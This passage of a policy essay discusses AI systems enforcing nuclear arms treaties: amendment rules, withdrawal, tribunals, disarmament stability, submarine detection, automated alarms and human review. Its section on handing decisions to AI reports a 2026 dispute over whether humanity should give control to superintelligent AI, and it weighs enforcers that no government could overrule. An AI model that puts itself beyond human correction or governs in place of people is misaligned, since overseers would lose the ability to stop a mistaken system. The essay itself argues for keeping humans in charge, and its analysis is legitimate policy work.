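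The power to amend the enforcer's instructions is nearly as important. In the less disastrous ending of *AI 2027*, a committee of officials and executives controls the most powerful American AI. The whole committee has to approve any change to the AI's instructions, and every member can read the logs of all the others' conversations with it, so nobody can secretly use it against the rest. A and B could adopt both rules. However, if either could veto any change, the treaty might not be updated while one of them developed a weapon the treaty didn't cover.

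The enforcer could penalize A by stopping an assembly line, releasing B from its next cut, or confiscating money that A had deposited in advance. The LessWrong discussion of *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* describes a hypothetical enforcer that is much stronger and uses robotic police to hold rival AIs to their agreed shares of resources in space. But using force against a nuclear-armed state could start the war that the treaty was supposed to prevent.

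There is still an argument for acting quickly. Shulman and Armstrong, in an early analysis of a race to build advanced AI, pointed out that other states can punish a violation of a nuclear treaty after the fact, but a state that secretly set off very rapid progress in AI might become strong enough to withstand any later sanctions. They thought early AI systems might help enforce safety rules, but warned that one country's monopoly on the technology could become permanent. An enforcer that had to act before a violator became too strong would have little time to confirm the violation.

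An AI enforcer would sometimes be wrong. If it made ten findings a year and one in 20 was mistaken, it would wrongly accuse a state about once every two years. Suppose it counts 110 new missiles in state A, and A replies that ten are dummies for training crews. The enforcer could halt production at once, since a halt would do A little harm if A turns out to be right. It should not destroy any missiles until a human tribunal has heard A's appeal.

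But governments can disable a tribunal. The World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped working in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new members. The treaty would need to specify what happens to penalties if nobody is left to hear an appeal. Letting them lapse would give a guilty state a reason to keep the tribunal empty, while keeping them in force would give its accuser a reason to do so.

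### A treaty that nobody can leave

Most arms treaties allow members to withdraw. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required six months' notice and New START required three. The right to withdraw makes a promise less binding, but it lets states respond to changes that the negotiators did not foresee. If countries A and B were each limited to 300 missiles and country C, which never joined, built 1,000, an enforcer that still held A and B to 300 would leave them both exposed.

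A long notice period might be enough to protect both sides. If A had to give two years' notice before leaving, and the enforcer kept the cap in place until the last day, B would have time to prepare its factories. Both could then start building at the same time, so A would get no head start from leaving.

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that a stable institution with badly chosen, inflexible goals could be an existential risk, but that some stability might be necessary to protect human rights. It suggests that it might be best for an institution to resist every source of change except a few approved ones, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. This is hard to apply to a treaty between rivals. If American voters could release the United States from the treaty's limits, the promise to China would be worth little, and if they needed China's agreement, they would have lost control of their own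 defence.

A fixed term that both governments can renew seems safer than a permanent treaty, because a mistake would eventually expire. But useful limits expire too, as they did when New START ended.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leading figures in the AI industry publicly disagreed about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, do so. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains its models not to undermine human oversight.

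Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

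Amodei's distinction between performing a task and governing is useful for arms control, though it doesn't settle every case. An AI that refuses to build a 101st missile is performing a task, because people have already set the limit at 100. Deciding that a country has forfeited its missiles, and taking them by force, is much closer to governing. A scheduler that revised the timetable of cuts every day would be somewhere in between.

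Delegation makes the most sense where human discretion is the problem. If A's leaders can overrule the agents in their factories, B still has to trust A's leaders, and the agents add little. Software that nobody in A could overrule would apply the same limit after an election, during a panic, or when a general wanted more missiles.

The case for human control is that rules sometimes produce terrible results, and people can notice this and stop. Citizens of a democracy can also remove a leader who makes bad decisions, but they may have no way to remove an armed enforcer. If a treaty fails because a government overruled its software, the rivals return to an arms race, which is dangerous but familiar, whereas there may be no way to recover from an armed enforcer with the wrong goals. This is a strong reason not to build one until researchers have much better evidence of what it would do.

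Whether a treaty under human control is binding depends on which humans can stop the cuts. If each government can stop its own, the treaty binds neither, but if officials from both governments must agree to stop them, people remain in charge and neither side can cheat alone. The human control Britain wants in its Manchester Compact might take either form.

Joint control would be uncomfortable in an emergency, when A might need B's permission to protect itself. Governments are more likely to accept it for actions they can reverse. A can restart an assembly line that the software has wrongly stopped, but it would need decades to replace a submarine fleet.

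## Would smaller forces under automated monitoring be stable?

If rival states abolished their nuclear weapons and used software to monitor for violations, they would still know how to build new ones. Thomas Schelling argued in 1962 that even total disarmament would therefore leave a kind of deterrence in place, because a state that rearmed could expect its rivals to do the same. Such a world would be stable only if no state could gain much by rearming first.

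### Deterrence without weapons

Schelling took up the question again in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009). He proposed describing a country's nuclear strength by a schedule of how many weapons it could produce and how soon. The United States needed about five years to build its first two. India, which has already made some, might need a few weeks or less.

In *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, Ford (2010) traces the idea of this kind of deterrence to 1946, when an American government report proposed spreading internationally run nuclear plants among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize theirs. In 1984 the writer Jonathan Schell proposed abolishing nuclear weapons but keeping the ability to make them, so that "factory would deter factory". The political scientist Kenneth Waltz replied that only the products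 of factories deter anyone. An aggressor could seize a city before its victim had rebuilt any weapons, and the victim might then decide that the city was not worth a nuclear war.

The danger of secret rearmament would depend on timing. Suppose countries A and B each need 90 days to build their first weapons, and A starts in secret. B's software detects this after 30 days, and B's leaders take another 10 days to decide how to respond. B's first weapons are then ready 40 days after A's. If both countries needed a year to build weapons, diplomats would have longer to stop the race, but A's lead would still be 40 days.

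AI could shorten that lead. If B noticed after five days and took another five to decide, A would lead by only ten days. But if A could build its weapons in 60 days and B still needed 90, A would lead by 30 days even if B noticed and responded instantly. Each country would therefore want to be able to rearm at least as fast as its rival. Waltz expected governments to worry about this constantly.

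Schelling feared that whoever got the first few nuclear weapons would use them to destroy the other side's laboratories, or to demand that it admit inspectors and stop. In a disarmed world, he wrote, "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis". Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, answered that states can resist the urge to strike first. Michael Mazarr, who edited a book on "virtual" arsenals in 1997, also thought it highly unlikely that states would plan to fire weapons as soon as they had assembled them. Ford finds this unconvincing unless the slower side's factories can survive an attack, because a government that is losing a war may not keep to its peacetime plans.

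Schelling also raised the possibility of a rearmament agreement, under which both sides would quickly build small deterrent forces and use the existing inspectors to check them. Brookings (2012) argued that an abolition treaty would need clear rules for when major powers could rearm after a violation. A managing system could run its timetable in reverse, letting each side add ten weapons a month up to 100. This might prevent a panic, but a government that disliked the treaty could trigger rearmament by accusing a rival of cheating.

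Countries that rely on nuclear weapons to offset an adversary's stronger conventional forces would have a further reason to refuse abolition, because they would give up much more than the United States would. Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025), in *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, point out that the United States is probably the country best able to defend itself without these weapons.

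### Fifty hidden weapons

Even if the treaty lets each side keep some weapons, cheating matters more as the agreed number falls. The table shows the effect of 50 hidden weapons, and how long a country secretly making five weapons a month would take to exceed its limit by 5 per cent.

| Agreed limit | Limit plus 50 hidden weapons | Increase | Time to exceed the limit by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,050 | 5% | 10 months |
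| 200 | 250 | 25% | 2 months |
| 100 | 150 | 50% | 1 month |
| 20 | 70 | 250% | 6 days |

The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn argued in 1960 that a country can correct a violation only if the violation's military effect is small relative to the existing balance. A group of arms control thinkers in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which included Schelling, used a related standard. As Gallagher explains in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, they considered verification adequate if it could deter militarily significant violations or detect them in time to prevent harm. By this standard, a cut from 1,000 weapons to 20 requires detecting violations 50 times as fast.

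AI might achieve that for new production, which involves deliveries, construction and staff. It would help much less with weapons or material that a country hid before the treaty began, because there may be no activity to detect. Schelling wrote that he could hide enough plutonium for a bomb in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator, and that perhaps only a whistle-blower could expose a government that did something similar.

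Comparing totals still does not show whether B could retaliate. Suppose B keeps all its weapons at known sites, one to a site, and each weapon A fires has a 70 per cent chance of destroying its target. With 1,000 weapons on each side, A could fire one at each site and leave B with about 300. If A had hidden another 50 weapons and fired those at the sites too, B would still have about 290.

If each side had 20 weapons and A was honest, an attack by A would leave B with about six weapons, and A's chance of destroying all 20 would be less than one in a thousand. If A had hidden another 50, it could fire three at every site and keep ten in reserve, and its chance of destroying all of B's weapons would be 58 per cent.

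But if ten of B's 20 weapons were on submarines that A could not find, at least ten would survive however many A had hidden. The ability to survive an attack can therefore matter more than the balance of numbers. According to *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson, 2013), the United States had 428 atomic weapons in 1951 and the Soviet Union had 25. American officials still worried that a surprise attack might cancel out their lead.

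*Arms Races and War Initiation* uses formal models to reach a compatible conclusion. If security depends on the ability to retaliate painfully, near-complete disarmament is dangerous, but mutual cuts to moderate levels should not make war more likely and may make it less likely.

### Counting a missile and aiming at it

A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Mobile missiles and submarines survive mainly because the enemy doesn't know where they are. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) lists better surveillance among the ways AI could make nuclear war more likely. A country can use the same satellites to count a rival's launchers for a treaty and to locate them for targeting.

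To attack a mobile launcher, A has to allow for how far the launcher could have moved. Suppose it travels at 40 kilometres an hour, A's analysts take 30 minutes to find it in a satellite image, and A's missile takes another 30 minutes to arrive. By then, the launcher could be anywhere within 40 kilometres of where the image showed it. If each warhead destroys any launcher within 4 kilometres, A would need about (40/4)² = 100 warheads to cover the area.

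If AI found the launcher in one minute, the radius would shrink to about 21 kilometres and A would need only 27 warheads. Nearly all the remaining delay is the missile's flight time, which faster image analysis cannot reduce. If the missile were fired from nearby and arrived in ten minutes, A would need only about four. Continuous tracking would be worse for B, because A could correct the missile's aim in flight. In practice, roads and terrain would limit where the launcher could go, so A might need fewer warheads in every case.

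B can make this much harder by hiding launchers in tunnels, deploying decoys, jamming radar satellites, and moving launchers when no satellite is overhead. A would also have to find nearly every launcher at about the same time. If it had a 95 per cent chance of locating each one independently, its chance of locating them all would be 0.6 per cent with 100 launchers and 36 per cent with 20. Deep cuts would therefore make better tracking more dangerous.

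Verification can use older and less frequent information than targeting can. A treaty could require B to bring each launcher to a known base every three months and let B hide it the rest of the time. Morić and Korda's plan similarly lets launchers stay unidentified on patrol, but it also asks both sides not to interfere with each other's satellites. That promise would protect the satellites that count missiles even if they were also helping to target those missiles.

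Some measures meant to calm a crisis would also create targets. Several proposals would remove warheads from their missiles and store them under international supervision. If 500 missiles in separate silos depended on warheads in ten depots, an attacker could disable all 500 by destroying the depots. Schelling called this a perverse kind of dispersal, since an attacker could stop a weapon by hitting the missile, the depot or the route between them. Inspectors would also have to know where the depots were.

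### Why submarines are harder to find

Light and most radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Layers of water at different temperatures bend the sound, while ships, waves and animals add noise. Missile submarines are also very quiet, and the long range of their missiles lets them patrol an enormous area.

Suppose B's submarines could be anywhere in 10 million square kilometres of ocean, and each of A's underwater sensors could detect them within 10 kilometres. A would need about 32,000 sensors to cover the area. If AI separated faint engine sounds from background noise well enough to double the range, each sensor would cover four times as much ocean, and A would need about 8,000.

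That would be a large improvement, but the sensors would still need power and a way to transmit their data. B could destroy some of them, make its submarines quieter, or release decoys that imitate their sound. A would do better to watch the narrow waters near B's ports and follow each submarine out to sea, where AI could help a small fleet of underwater drones keep track of it. The ocean's size would protect B much less if A never lost contact.

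A treaty can make this problem better or worse. Suppose B may keep 200 warheads at sea, and A has an 80 per cent chance of finding each submarine. If B puts 100 warheads on each of two submarines, A has a 64 per cent chance of finding both. If B spreads the warheads over ten submarines, the chance of finding all ten falls to 11 per cent. B would therefore be safer if it reduced the number of warheads on each submarine rather than the number of submarines, although this would save less money.

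This calculation assumes that A finds each submarine independently. A breakthrough in detection might expose them all, and A would have a strong reason to keep it secret. B could not easily rule out such a breakthrough. Rapid progress in AI could therefore make governments less confident in their submarines even if they remained well hidden.

### Moving the competition into software

States that limit one kind of weapon can spend the savings on another, as they did with aircraft carriers after the naval treaty of 1922. Today they could spend them on drones, cyber weapons or AI research. An armed force can send new software to thousands of drones overnight, while a submarine may take years to build.

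Software can also change how effective the weapons already counted by the treaty are, and monitoring software that only counted missiles would not detect the change. In the earlier example, 1,000 missiles with a 70 per cent chance of hitting their targets left B with 300 weapons. If a guidance update raised the chance to 90 per cent, B would have only 100 left. Without the update, A would need about 950 more missiles to achieve the same result.

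Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think governments cannot solve this by limiting AI as well. They point out that the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a cyberattack at noon, with no change that an inspector could see. As an example of how fast abilities can change, they cite Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude, another Anthropic model, largely wrote the section containing these arguments.)

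They are right that counting models would reveal little, but they go too far in saying that computing power cannot be inspected or limited. They want the United States to deny advanced chips to China, which requires knowing where many of the chips go. They acknowledge that current controls are leaky, citing an alleged fraud over servers in Singapore and Chinese organisations that sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. Export controls can be useful even if they only slow a rival down, but a treaty needs more complete information because one undeclared data centre might give one side an advantage.

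A secure second-strike force reduces this danger without requiring anyone to inspect the software. Better guidance does not help A hit a submarine it cannot find, and a large fleet of drones cannot stop a missile it cannot reach. Governments that kept such a force could therefore tolerate a lot of unmonitored progress, but they would need to watch closely for advances in submarine detection, missile defence and attacks on command networks.

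### Three countries under the same ceiling

Suppose the United States, Russia and China may each keep 1,000 nuclear weapons. Each then faces 2,000 held by the other two. Any equal ceiling leaves each country outnumbered by the other two combined, and unequal ceilings cannot fix this for all three. If the United States had at least as many weapons as Russia and China together, and Russia had at least as many as the United States and China together, China could have none.

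In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that the United States must now deter two major nuclear powers at once. He notes that Russian and Chinese bombers have landed in each other's countries during joint exercises, and warns that either country might exploit a war between the United States and the other.

If all of A's weapons were at known sites and B and C attacked together, they could fire two weapons at each site. With the same 70 per cent accuracy, A would have about 90 left, compared with 300 after an attack by one country. Under an equal ceiling, each country would need more than 3,300 weapons to have 300 left after a joint attack by the other two.

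A joint attack of this kind would use up all of B's and C's weapons, leaving neither able to deter the other, so they would need unusual trust in each other to attempt it. If each held back half of its weapons, A would again have about 300 left. If A kept 300 weapons on submarines that nobody could find, it would still have them after either attack. The three countries could therefore accept equal numbers more easily if each had a secure force.

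A violation would be more complicated with three parties. Suppose each is limited to 1,000 weapons, C secretly builds 100 more, and the treaty lets A and B respond. If each may match the combined excess of its two rivals, A and B each add 100. Each then faces an excess of 200 and adds another 100, and the totals keep rising. If each may match only the larger of its rivals' excesses, all three stop at 1,100. A scheduler could easily apply the second rule, but A and B would each have to accept that their two rivals together had 200 extra weapons.

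Other countries complicate this further. Britain, France, India and Pakistan each have fewer than 300 nuclear weapons, according to Perkovich and colleagues. Russia might want to count the British and French weapons on the American side, while China would have to consider India, which would have to consider Pakistan.

### Responding to an alarm

If a violator can gain a lead in days, its rivals may want software to respond automatically. Suppose A and B each program their systems to restart weapons production as soon as the other does. B's software starts B's production line by mistake. A's software correctly detects this and starts A's line. B's software now has real evidence that A is building weapons, so under these rules both lines keep running.

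A delay could prevent this. If B's program had to wait three days for a new image, that image would probably reveal the mistake. But a real violator would also gain three more days. That would matter little to a country with 200 weapons safely at sea, but it could matter a great deal to one with none.

Even an accurate detector could make a crisis worse. Ford recounts a claim by Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, that the Soviet Union raised the alert level of its nuclear forces during several Cold War crises without American intelligence noticing. AI would make such alerts much harder to miss. If the United States had automatically raised its own alert level in response to each one, the Soviet Union would have had a real American alert to worry about.

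The best-known case for human review is from 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. Horowitz worries that an officer in the same position might trust an AI system too much to question it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. He expects people to overestimate such systems when they are new, and perhaps to underestimate them once they have improved.

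A reviewer who sees a hundred false alarms a year gets practice at doubting the software, but may dismiss a real alarm. If the software improved until it made only one mistake in ten years, the reviewer might approve that mistake without much thought. Regular test alarms would help. Reviewers also need to be free to disagree, unlike the KGB officers in Operation RYAN who reported warning signs they did not believe. Replacing human reviewers with a language model would be unwise, because models gave inconsistent advice in simulated crises.

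Software could automatically order a new image or ask the other government for an explanation, since neither does much harm if the alarm is false. Restarting weapons production is much harder to undo, so people should make that decision. Horowitz also suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, so that governments could share information about what they had deployed.

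He argues more broadly that states take fewer dangerous risks with AI when they are confident in their second-strike forces. A government that feared losing its forces or its leaders in a first strike might hand more of the response to machines. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter for such a situation. By most accounts, it would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the general staff. Experts disagree about whether it was ever fully in service. Cuts that made forces more vulnerable could encourage governments to build more such systems.

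### Do rivals want stability?

Trachtenberg thinks that Russia and China want to overturn the American-led order, and that they use arms control only for that purpose. He quotes the strategist Colin Gray's view that arms control works best when states need it least. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, makes a similar argument from a century of cases. She thinks American negotiators wrongly assume that rivals share their goals, will reciprocate restraint and will keep their promises.

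Her evidence includes the Soviet build-up after the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers and missile defences in 1972. The Soviet Union had about 8,400 nuclear weapons in 1967 and about 40,200 in 1986, according to Perkovich and colleagues, while the American total fell from about 31,300 to 23,300. This is strong evidence that American restraint was not enough to stop the Soviet build-up.

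The 1972 agreements are weaker evidence that limits do nothing, because they did not limit warheads, and both countries put several on each missile. Schelling later regretted that the United States had missed an early chance to restrain this practice. Dodge also says the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited American research on missile defence, but research remained legal.

The record on nuclear tests is also mixed. Moscow has not openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1990, nor has China since 1996, although Dodge writes that none of America's rivals reciprocated when it stopped testing. The American allegation about China in 2020 concerns an explosion too small for the monitoring network to detect reliably, so restraint has held best where others could check it.

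The INF Treaty of 1987 is hard to reconcile with Gray's maxim because it eliminated a whole class of missiles while the Soviet arsenal was close to its peak. Relations were already improving under Gorbachev, but the maxim becomes very hard to test if every successful treaty counts as proof that the two sides hardly needed it. Critics of arms control have a stronger argument in the treaty's later history, since Russia violated it and the United States left it.

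Like Russia and China, the United States has sought advantage over its rivals. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* points out that the United States pursued both nuclear stability and the ability to coerce its rivals. Gallagher describes how officials under Ronald Reagan wanted forces superior to the Soviet Union's. Treaties can survive such ambitions as long as each side expects to do better inside them than outside. Software that monitored compliance would not change a government's view of whether it was better off in a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg note that after the First World War, the Allies knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did not stop it.

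Defenders of arms control need not assume that rivals are friendly. The Quincy Institute argues that nuclear cooperation serves the interests of the United States, Russia and China. Without it, American allies near Russia and China might build their own nuclear weapons, which would be bad for both countries. Perkovich and colleagues think that restraint and better political relations reinforce each other and can also decline together.

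Limits also reduce the need to plan for the worst. Suppose country A has 500 missiles that can each carry up to four warheads, and a treaty limits it to 1,000 warheads. If monitoring is good enough to rule out an excess of more than 5 per cent, its rival B can plan for 1,050. Without the treaty or the monitoring, a cautious B might plan for 2,000, even if A never intended to exceed 1,000. A would then see B's preparations and might decide that it needed the extra warheads.

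New START provides some support for this. After Russia suspended its participation, the State Department was still confident that Moscow had not gone far above the limits. Perhaps Russia complied only because it did not want many more deployed warheads at the time. Even if so, the limit was useful to American planners because it gave them a number they could check.
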